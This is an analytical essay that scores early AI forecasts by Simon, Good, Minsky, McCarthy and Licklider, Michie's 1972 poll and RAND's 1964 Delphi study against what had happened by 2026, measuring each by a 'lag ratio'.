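The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. It is certainly important, but it doesn't meet Simon and Newell's own standard, because they had praised the Logic Theorist for finding proofs and specifically excluded programs that only verify them. Simon must have applied a looser standard in 1994, when he counted this prediction as fulfilled. He was most likely relying on the four-colour theorem, since the Robbins proof was still two years away.

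In the Robbins case the machine did find the proof. The conjecture was that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and good mathematicians had failed to prove it for 60 years. But little other mathematics depended on it, so many mathematicians would hesitate to call it important. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was clearly important and was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

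Taken literally, the prediction requires the computer to discover the *theorem*, so the machine would have to come up with the statement as well as the proof. The Riemann hypothesis does not qualify, because Riemann proposed it. The results that OpenAI published in October 2026 do not qualify either, because its model worked on about 4,000 problems that it had been given, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI*. The 48-step method comes closest, because the program found the number as well as the method, though people had set the goal. On this reading the prediction is arguably unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 6.9.

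Simon's own example of machine discovery was BACON, a program he worked on in the 1970s. He gave it each planet's distance from the sun (*D*) and the time the planet takes to go round it (*P*). When two quantities rose together, BACON divided one by the other, and when one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. It tried *D*/*P*, then *D*²/*P*, and then the product of the two, *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, which took Kepler ten years to find. But Simon's group had told BACON which two quantities to compare, and choosing them was part of Kepler's achievement.

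The talk describes the Logic Theorist as discovering *proofs*, so the fairest reading of the prediction is that a machine had to find the proof of a theorem that mathematicians care about. The lag ratio is then 3.9 if the Robbins conjecture was important enough, and nearly 7 if it was not.

### Music and psychology

For the music prediction to come true, critics must value the music itself, beyond the novelty of a computer having written it. The Illinois computer chose notes at random and rejected those that broke rules of counterpoint. One judge already found the result interesting in 1957, so Simon and Newell were predicting a step from "interesting" to "considerable aesthetic value".

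The best early evidence for the music prediction is from 1997, when a pianist at the University of Oregon played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by a music professor and one by a program that the composer David Cope had written. The audience decided that the program's piece was the real Bach. If this counts as fulfilment, the lag ratio is 4, the same as for chess, but the judges were listeners, not critics. Cope had also built the program from Bach's scores and chosen which of its pieces the public heard, so some of the credit is his. Computers now write passable songs on request, and a few of these songs have reached sales charts, but popularity is not the same as critical approval. The prediction has probably come true by now, though nobody can date it with confidence.

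Simon predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about computer programs. The prediction is often quoted without its last few words. Conversable Economist's version ends at "or of qualitative statements", which would have made the prediction true when Simon made it, since most theories in psychology are qualitative statements.

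Simon meant this literally. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) that a theory of problem solving should predict how someone will do on a given task and explain which processes they use. A program can do both if it goes through the same steps as a person. To test whether a program did so, Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems and compared what they said with a record of the program's steps.

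Few psychologists took up Simon and Newell's approach before the deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, one of the likeliest places to adopt it, and found that the center had still run no simulations of thought by 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for about 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even at Carnegie, where Simon and Newell had government money for simulation from about 1961, most of their younger colleagues stayed as close to older methods as they dared. Interest grew in the 1970s, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein credit the personal computer with much of the change.

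Psychologists who study memory and reasoning came to describe the mind as processing information, so a generous scorer could say the prediction had come true in those fields by about 1980, a lag ratio of 2.3. But "most theories in psychology" also includes theories of personality, social behaviour and mental illness, few of which are about programs. Gobet adds that Simon, in his last years, was sometimes disappointed to see his approach lose ground to neural networks and then to neuroscience. The prediction is best scored as unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 6.9.

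Simon disagreed with scores like these. In a 1998 email, which Rapaport and Simon (1998) published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. Berliner recalled him defending the chess prediction as a way to motivate researchers to pursue important goals. If that was the aim, ten years may have been more of a target than an estimate. Yet Simon said in 1957 that he had based the predictions on existing programs and the speed of research, which is how people make estimates.

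### Simon's 1960 forecast of occupations

Simon is also famous for writing in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Judged out of context, this prediction is unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 66 ÷ 20, or 3.3. I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky made similar forecasts of human-level machines in the same years. But Muehlhauser (2016), an earlier study of AI forecasts, read the sentence in context and found that people exaggerate the hype in it. In the next sentence, which is about economics, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that deals with rough or irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services where people meet face to face.

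Comparative advantage is the principle that each worker should do what they are *relatively* best at, even if someone else is better at everything. In Simon's example, which Langlois quotes, computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. An hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. As long as computer time is limited, firms should use it for bookkeeping, so bookkeepers become a smaller share of workers and stenographers a larger one. The principle implies that people will have something to do, but not that the work will pay well.

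Simon worked out the consequences in an essay of the same year, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which looked ahead to 1985. He expected fewer people in factory and clerical jobs and a larger share in maintenance, design and personal service. Managers would supervise less and plan more. He was confident that face-to-face work would grow but much less sure which occupations it would involve, suggesting that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". He also expected machines to match the brain's problem solving before they could replace "the eyes, the hands, and the legs". The decade he allowed for matching the brain was far too short, but he was right about the order, since AI now proves famous theorems while robots still struggle to work in an untidy kitchen.

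In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Levy and Murnane wrote that Simon was "largely right" and would have won any prize for foretelling the future. More than half of employed American adults had blue-collar or clerical jobs in 1970, compared with less than 40% when Levy and Murnane wrote and roughly 35% by 2023. Face-to-face work also grew, with private education and health care rising from about 5% of American payroll jobs in 1960 to about 16% in 2023.

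The decline in clerical work came later than Simon predicted, however. Clerical workers rose from about 15% of employed Americans in 1960 to nearly 19% in 1980, the opposite of what he forecast for 1985. *Automation of America Offices, 1985-2000*, a government study published in 1985, still described office work as a growing part of every industry. Levy and Murnane's comparison of 1970 with the early 2000s confirms the direction of Simon's forecast but can't test his date. They also found that jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, among managers and engineers as well as janitors and security guards, and that the pay gap between the two ends widened. In 1979 the average thirty-year-old man with a degree earned 17% more than one with only a high school diploma. By 2004 he earned over 50% more.

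*Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an online tribute, says that Simon, like everyone, was wrong about the long-term impact of computerisation, but gives no details. Computers only partly explain the change in jobs, since many factory jobs and, later, some call centres moved abroad.

Simon may have been right about jobs partly for the wrong reason. He expected machines to be able to do everything by about 1980, and people to keep some of the work because machines were relatively better at the rest. In 1983, after the twenty years had passed, he told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. But people kept most of the work because machines couldn't do it. Employment since 1960 is therefore weak evidence about whether comparative advantage would protect people's jobs from machines that could do any of them.

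## Early dates for human-level machine intelligence

Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is probably the best-known early date for human-level machine intelligence, but other people gave dates in the same period. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave four between 1958 and 1970, which show how one forecaster's estimate changed as the years passed and no such machine was built.

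### Good's four dates

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on perceptrons, networks of artificial neurons trained by strengthening the connections that lead to right answers. In the written version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range of 1972 to 1988, with a central estimate of 1978.

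*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is well above human level, but Good wrote that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. His dates for an ultraintelligent machine can therefore also serve as dates for human-level machine intelligence.

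Today's models far surpass the cleverest people at some intellectual activities but not others, so all four forecasts are unresolved by Good's definition. The dates for 1962 and 1970 come from Muehlhauser, who traced the original texts.

| When Good wrote | Date he gave | Years ahead | Lag ratio by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 1978 (1972 to 1988) | 20 | At least 3.4 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 | At least 4.0 |
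| 1965 | More probable than not by the end of 2000 | At most 35 | At least 1.7 |
| 1970 | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 | At least 2.3 |

Good's view probably changed very little between 1958 and 1965, although his date stayed at 1978 in 1962 and then moved to 2000 in 1965. The later date was a deadline, while the earlier one was when he expected the machine "if it is done during the next 100 years". In 1958 he rated that condition only "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He was therefore giving slightly better than even odds that the machine would come within a century, and he expected it well before 2000 if it did. That is almost what he wrote in 1965. Quoting his 1958 estimate of 20 years without the condition makes him sound more confident than he was.

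Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date for such a machine 16 years later. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected it within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers.

His early date came from his view in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that with many times the money, engineers could then reach the level of a human baby, and that a small percentage more would give them a baby Newton, which they could educate and ask to design a better machine. He estimated the cost at $500 million, to within a factor of ten. His argument implies that the last steps would be cheap and quick, but chess programs took decades to get from an amateur's level to a champion's.

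Good was much more accurate about how the machine would work. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does, and be very good with ordinary language. He also thought the network might learn the meanings of words itself, so that nobody would have to solve all the problems of semantics first. Today's language models fit this description well, although reinforcement is only part of their training. He was wrong to suggest tiny radio transmitters for the wiring.

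Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design better machines until they far surpassed human intelligence. People would no longer need to work, and the outcome could be Utopia or human extinction. These predictions can't be judged until such a machine exists, but a related claim has already failed. In 1959 he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. Instead, AI programs of limited ability were in wide use for years before any of them could do research. As Good had hoped, work on ordinary computers lengthened the transition, which he thought would give people time to adapt.

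### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was about as optimistic as Good but vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence". None had when he died in 2016, but that doesn't prove his forecast wrong, because he said only that they might.

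Minsky was firmer in 1967, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers still couldn't hold a conversation. His description fits the computers of 2026 fairly well, which gives a lag ratio of 2.0 to 2.4.

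The forecast most often quoted against Minsky is much bolder. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell jokes, and a few months later it would be a genius. Other researchers supposedly found this a little wishful and suggested 15 years. Taken at face value, Minsky's forecast has a lag ratio of at least 56 ÷ 8, or 7.

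Minsky probably never said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence:

- Two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview that appeared in 1997 he called it "made up".
- Bert Raphael, one of the researchers who had spent time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but the team was changing computers during his visit and never gave him a demonstration.
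- Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor.

Minsky's denial would be weak evidence if he had made it only after the forecast failed, but according to Crevier he objected as soon as he saw the article, years before the deadline. His rebuttal seems to be lost, since Muehlhauser ended by asking whether anyone still had a copy. The estimate Minsky published under his own name in 1967 is better evidence for his denial. To have made the forecast in the article, he would have had to shorten that estimate from a generation to under a decade in three years, while his colleagues were finding the work harder than they had expected.

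### Forecasts that allowed for 500 years

Minsky later said that he had actually agreed at the time with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence. In a 1977 article, McCarthy said that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take five to 500 years.

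McCarthy's 1977 forecast of 5 to 500 years cannot be proved too early until 2477, so he would deserve little credit for getting the timing right. He gave no best guess, but the geometric middle of his range is 50 years, or 2027. He was right that new ideas had to come before the money, though AI companies have since spent far more than his figure of 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. The forecast did not include any social effects, but in a speech prepared for a 1972 meeting he had predicted that AI would let us understand the consequences of different policies much better. There is little sign of that yet.

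McCarthy may not always have been so careful. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser found no source from before 1977 for the long range, and none from before 1981 for Minsky's agreement with it. He guessed that in the early years McCarthy was about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky. If so, McCarthy and Minsky later remembered themselves as more cautious than they had been.

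The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was already cautious in 1960. His paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" predicted a long period in which people and computers would work closely together before machines could think for themselves. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider said this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

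- **Timing:** Researchers had early versions of the partnership by 1965. In 1963, for example, Ivan Sutherland had shown a program that let people draw on a computer screen. Most professionals got nothing of the kind until personal computers spread in the 1980s. The partnership then lasted about 60 years instead of 15, if it ended when models began to settle famous open problems largely by themselves, which is a lag ratio of 4. The true figure is inside his range, but a range of 10 to 500 years is hard to miss.
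- **Mechanism:** Right, for most of those 60 years. He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Scientists and engineers used computers in just this way. The division is now breaking down, since models also propose hypotheses.
- **Social effect:** Licklider said these years should be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind". They may have been, but nobody can measure it.

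Licklider made the best of the early forecasts because he predicted the stage before human-level machines, in which people and computers would work closely together. Most of his colleagues overlooked this stage, but in 1965 Good also expected people and machines in very close partnership to perform the best intellectual feats until the ultraintelligent machine arrived.

### The poll of 1972

The forecasts so far came from famous men who chose to make them, but Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, asked other researchers for theirs. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie published the answers as a graph,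 and Armstrong's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists the counts, which add up to 63.

| Answer | People | Share | Implied date | Lag ratio if the models of 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 | – |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 | 5.4 |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% | 1992 | 2.7 |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | 2022 | 1.08 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | After 2022 | – |

Summaries of the poll disagree about how many participants expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years. On these counts, 17 of 63 did, or 27%, which matches the percentages Muehlhauser took from a separate 1973 account of the poll by Firschein and colleagues. But according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all the participants thought it would take more than 20 years. This is most likely a slip of wording, because 62 of the 63 chose 20 years *or* more. The same page correctly describes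 the answers as roughly divided between 20, 50 and more than 50 years.

The median answer in Michie's survey was that human-level machine intelligence was 50 years away. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that most later surveys of AI researchers had given shorter medians, of 30 to 40 years. She added that, as of 2015, nearly three quarters of the answers to Michie's survey had not yet proved wrong.

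The 50-year period ended in 2022. The 17 people who answered 10 or 20 years were wrong by a wide margin. The 20 who answered 50 were also wrong if held to the exact year, since no system at the end of 2022 could reliably do an ordinary adult's intellectual work. But the form offered only five answers, so someone who expected the machine in 40 or 60 years might well have ticked 50. The 26 who chose the longest option, more than 50 years, were right, though that answer set no upper limit.

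How close the median came depends on what "adult human level" means, and the questionnaire's wording was loose. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found an earlier copy in the archives that asks about intelligence "approximating that of adult humans". If that means desk work, the models of 2026 have a good claim to meet it. They write, translate, answer questions in every school subject, finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that no adult had proved. On that reading, the median answer was about four years too early, which is very good for a forecast made half a century ahead.

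Michie himself seems to have had a more demanding standard in mind. In the article that reported the poll, he argued that a trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine than the flight to the Moon. The Moon's environment was simple enough to describe with equations, but on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather wet. An intelligent system had to cope with such surroundings, recover when a plan failed, and learn from its record of failures. Software agents now do much of this on a computer, but no robot runs errands as dependably as an ordinary adult. By this standard the forecast is unresolved, and the median answer has a lag ratio of at least 1.08.

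Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". We can't turn these answers into probabilities, because Michie gave no counts and people differ about how likely a "substantial" risk is. We also can't score them, because the question had no date. But they show that worry about a takeover was common among working computer scientists in 1972, even though most of them thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

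Michie had first used the questionnaire that June, at a meeting of ten men he had organised on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Good's 1965 article was on the reading list. The group's list of risks included losing control of systems too complex to understand, new tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. At the end they signed a statement that the field needed more time to develop, and they recommended no action. McCarthy, who attended, said it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this disingenuous, since the participants were speculating freely, and thinks fear for their funding was part of the reason.

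### Collections of published dates

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published dates for the arrival of AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Simon's forecast of twenty years and Good's first estimate both fall in that range. If people say "about twenty years" whenever they are asked, we can learn little from their dates about when AI will arrive.

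Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and people have often repeated this as a reason to ignore experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet. Their public data did not divide the forecasters into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. Whether the experts were better remained an open question, because nobody had tested it.

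The collection also contains little from the early decades. Apart from Michie's poll, which 63 people answered, Grace found only eleven predictions in it from before 1980. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in a later version by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups supplied 46 of the 65, or 71%. (Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29, but it must be 19.) The finding that forecasters tend to say "twenty years" is therefore mostly about people who wrote long after 1980.

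Armstrong, writing on Sotala's behalf, compared Michie's poll with the published dates and found its respondents clearly more pessimistic. He suggested that people who volunteer predictions are more optimistic than their colleagues, though he admitted that one poll is weak evidence. Such a difference would be unsurprising, since a scientist who expects no human-level machine for fifty years has little reason to announce it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI gave no timetable.

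Some early experts expressed doubts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a job anyone could easily describe, a description that fits neural networks well. In the same discussion, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1963 Shannon wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

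The usual story that early AI researchers as a group promised human-level machines within twenty years is exaggerated. It relies on a few outspoken people, Simon's sentence taken out of context, and a quotation that Minsky denied. But the field's leaders were optimistic, and Michie's poll can't show what ordinary researchers thought in 1960. By 1972 they had seen a decade and a half of slow progress, which may have made them cautious.

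A careful outsider might have recognized at the time that the optimism was unjustified. In 2016, with fifty years of hindsight, Muehlhauser guessed that he could well have believed people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for under 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. He thought that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

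## Two expert panels, 1964 and 1973

Michie questioned each computer scientist once and published the answers. Eight years earlier, the RAND Corporation had tried a method in which experts saw a summary of one another's answers and could then change their own. Olaf Helmer and his colleagues at RAND had named it Delphi, after the Greek oracle. Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Helmer describe the trial in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964).

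### How the Delphi method works

RAND's researchers trusted experts but distrusted meetings, because the loudest speaker may win and people are slow to abandon an opinion they have stated in front of colleagues. Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that RAND had also tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters. The researchers could check those forecasts within 24 hours, whereas the 1964 forecasts would take decades to check.

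Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. About half were from RAND, 35 as employees and seven as consultants. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 people per panel replying to each.

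1. In the first round, the experts wrote down developments that they thought possible within 50 years, and the organisers merged the answers into one list.
2. In the second, each expert divided 100 percentage points for each item among a series of periods, ending with "later than 2013" and "never". The organisers worked out the year by which that expert's probability reached 50%.
3. In the third, the organisers told the panel where most people agreed and invited dissenters to explain themselves. On disputed items they asked for the year by which the event was 50% likely and the year by which it was 90% likely. Anyone whose 50% date was unusually early or late had to give a reason.
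4. In the fourth, they passed on the minority's reasons, without names, and asked for the dates again.

The organisers summarised each item by its median, the date with half the answers on either side, and its quartiles, which enclose the middle half. For reliable weather forecasts, the science panel's median was 1975 and its quartiles were 1972 and 1988. The median suits such questions because nobody can calculate an average if some of the answers are "never".

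Opinions did move closer together. On questions the organisers asked more than once, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths (about 63%) of its original size. It shrank least on the automation panel, to 73%.

Some of that convergence came from changes to the questions, though the experts may also have persuaded one another. The automation panel first considered "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with an easier milestone, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was then 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they made the milestone easier again by explaining that "comprehend" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990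 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

### The automation panel's dates

The automation panel ended with 25 forecasts. Gordon and Helmer drew the medians on a graph in order of date and printed only some of them as numbers, so some rows below show a span that contains the median. Quartiles are in brackets. Lag ratios are measured from 1964.

| Forecast | Median | When it arrived, and by what test | Lag ratio |
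|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–77) | 1975: computers tracked flights at all the main US control centres, though not every small aircraft | 1.1 |
| Direct link from stores to banks | 1974–79 | 1974: terminals in Nebraska supermarkets | 0.7–1.0 |
| Automatic libraries that find and copy texts | 1974–79 | About 1997: university readers could search and print old journals online | 2.2–3.3 |
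| Automated searching of legal information | 1974–79 | 1973: the Lexis service for lawyers | 0.6–0.9 |
| Language translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | About 2016: usually grammatical on general text | 3.5–5.2 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | 1981: driverless trains on a city line in Kobe, Japan | 1.1–1.7 |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–97) | Unresolved: people still do national planning | At least 4.1 |
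| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | About 2023: chatbots could do it for most complaints | 2.3–3.9 |
| Widespread robot services, including in the home | About 1988 | Unresolved | At least 2.6 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | 2023: on the verbal parts of a standard test | 2.3 |
| Universal language evolved from automated communication | 1990–2000 | Unresolved | At least 1.7 |
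| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020: cars with nobody at the wheel carried paying passengers | 1.2–2.2 |
| Newspapers sent to the home and printed there | 1990–2010 | About 1996: newspapers on the web | 0.7–1.2 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Unresolved: implants help paralysed people but do not extend intelligence | At least 1.3 |
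| International guarantee of a minimum living standard, paid for by automation | 2024 (2018–2100) | Unresolved | At least 1.0 |

The median lag ratio of the fifteen forecasts is about 1.7, using the midpoint of each range, and it could rise because five forecasts are unresolved. Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions did much worse, with ratios of about four or more for chess and an important theorem.

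The 1964 panel expected that by about 1988, 24 years later, robots would be widely used to collect refuse, inspect sewers and work as "household slaves". Many homes have a robot vacuum cleaner and remote-controlled machines inspect sewers, but very few homes have a machine that does general housework. By December 2026, 62 years had passed, so the lag ratio is at least 62 ÷ 24, or about 2.6.

A small difference in how a forecast is worded can change the date it came true by decades. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a program that turned Russian into rough English, and from 1977 another program translated Canadian weather bulletins into French, but correct grammar on general text took until about 2016. Similarly, in 1972 a program in Leeds diagnosed acute abdominal pain more accurately than senior doctors did. If that counts, the forecast for medical diagnosis came true early instead of late.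 The table uses the stricter test in both cases, because the panel specified correct grammar and did not limit diagnosis to one complaint. A minority on the panel had good reasons to expect diagnosis to take more than 25 years: doctors cannot put numbers on some symptoms, and bacteria and viruses keep changing.

The experts mainly gave dates, but a few items also imply how a change would come about, and they were usually wrong about it. "Automated highways" suggests that the road would help to steer, whereas today's driverless cars carry their own sensors and computers. The panel expected newspapers to arrive by facsimile, on paper, but most people read them on a screen. It also expected automated communication to produce a universal language, but translation software has made a shared language less necessary. The prediction of computers made on a production line "with motivation by education"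 was closer. Companies now build a language model and then shape its behaviour with examples and feedback, as Turing had proposed for his child machine.

Some of the panel's best ideas are missing from the final 25. The second questionnaire included pocket-sized high-speed computers, a permanent phone number for each person, and paying for everything by credit card, which together come close to describing a smartphone. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had set aside some items early that they should have explored more thoroughly.

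The panel's 90% dates can be used to test its calibration. For events with a median no later than 2000, the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. For example, an event given an even chance of arriving within 20 years would be given a 90% chance of arriving within 36. If the panel was well calibrated, about half of its forecasts should have a lag ratio of 1 or less, and about nine in ten should have a ratio of 1.8 or less.

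Eleven of the forecasts in the table have medians no later than 2000. Two of these, store links and legal searching, arrived by the median date. At least six (five under the easier test for diagnosis) had a lag ratio above 1.8, whereas a well-calibrated panel would have had about one such forecast. The panel was therefore overconfident as well as too early. But the misses are not independent, since computers' poor pattern recognition held back translation, diagnosis and robots. The fifteen forecasts in the table are also only part of the list. Most of the others are harder to date, such as education becoming "a respectable leisure pastime".

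### Jobs, remedies and wiretapping

The panel expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the 1964 work force by about 1975. Clerical workers held far fewer than 25% of jobs, so the forecast could come true only if every clerical job and many others disappeared within 11 years. Instead, the clerical share of jobs was still rising in 1975. The forecast is hard to judge after that date, because nobody has counted displaced workers since 1964, and "displacement" might include a typist who became a receptionist. If the forecast has still not come true, its lag ratio is at least 62 ÷ 11, or 5.6, which is higher than any in the table.

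Almost everyone on the panel agreed that unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The majority was right that there would be no upheaval, but countermeasures had little to do with it, since the mass unemployment they were supposed to cure did not come.

The panel members proposed ten remedies and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and probability. They ranked creating new types of employment first and retraining second. Many new types of job did appear, though mostly because businesses created them. Retraining was an easy forecast because Congress had already passed a retraining law in 1962. The panel rated a law shortening the working week by 20% as moderately to highly probable, but the standard American week is still 40 hours. It rated lowering the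 retirement age by five years as moderately probable, but in 1983 Congress voted to raise the full pension age gradually from 65 to 67.

Gordon and Helmer noticed that the three ratings were highly correlated. The experts thought the measures they liked would work and would be adopted, which suggests some wishful thinking. Gordon and Helmer were gloomier than most of the panel. They thought an automated economy might need only the most able people to run it, and that earning a living might become a privilege. They suggested services might need protection from automation, although the panel had ranked laws of this kind last.

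The panel did not expect the international guarantee of a minimum living standard until 2024, about half a century after the mass displacement of workers. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, written for RAND, Bauman (2020) notes that a few countries have experimented with basic incomes but that no worldwide one exists.

The panel predicted surveillance too late. It put "centralized (possibly random) wire tapping" last of the 25, after 2024. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American and British intelligence agencies were already intercepting communications in bulk. If that counts as fulfilment, the lag ratio is below 49 ÷ 60, or 0.82.

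### Verdicts on the method

Gordon judged the whole study more favorably than the lag ratios suggest. Looking back, he listed 13 forecasts as on target, including automated translation, and five as big misses, including nuclear fusion power and a landing on Mars. Bauman also counts translation as a success. Both mainly considered whether a development had happened at all, so a forecast could be forty years too early and still count as a hit. Gordon had also helped run the study, and he called his review "cursory".

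Gordon mentions an earlier review by Robert Ament, who in 1970 compared the forecasts with those of a repeat study from 1969. The comparison could show whether the two panels agreed, but it could show little about whether they were right, because most of the automation panel's dates were still in the future. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, returned to the people who had contributed to a different Delphi forecast in 1969. After only about eight years, they could see that their forecasts had been too optimistic, and many were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

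RAND itself published a severe critique of the Delphi method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman complained of vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, and no consistent definition of an expert. In many cases, experts and lay people gave indistinguishable answers. He thought the method produced agreement by "manipulated group suggestion", and recommended that companies and governments stop using it until experiments had established its validity.

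The 1964 study supports some of this. The science panel's median date for the widespread, socially accepted use of personality-changing drugs was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question, and people had joined and left the panel. New evidence could hardly explain a 67-year change within a few months. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous.

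But Sackman himself said he had not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not compare the method systematically with its rivals. In 1968 RAND tested Delphi and its obvious rival, the face-to-face meeting, on university students, and discussion made a group's estimate less accurate more often than not. The questions were about facts in an almanac, however, and a group may be good at pooling half-remembered facts without being good at predicting the future.

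Gordon and Helmer answered another objection with mathematics. A panel member had complained that publishing a forecast might change the outcome and so make the forecast false. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is the probability of an event after the organisers announce that its probability is *x*. If the announcement has no effect, *f*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. If people react by trying to prevent the event, *f*(*x*) falls as *x* rises. In both cases, provided that *f* changes smoothly, there is a value *x*₀ for which

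*f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀

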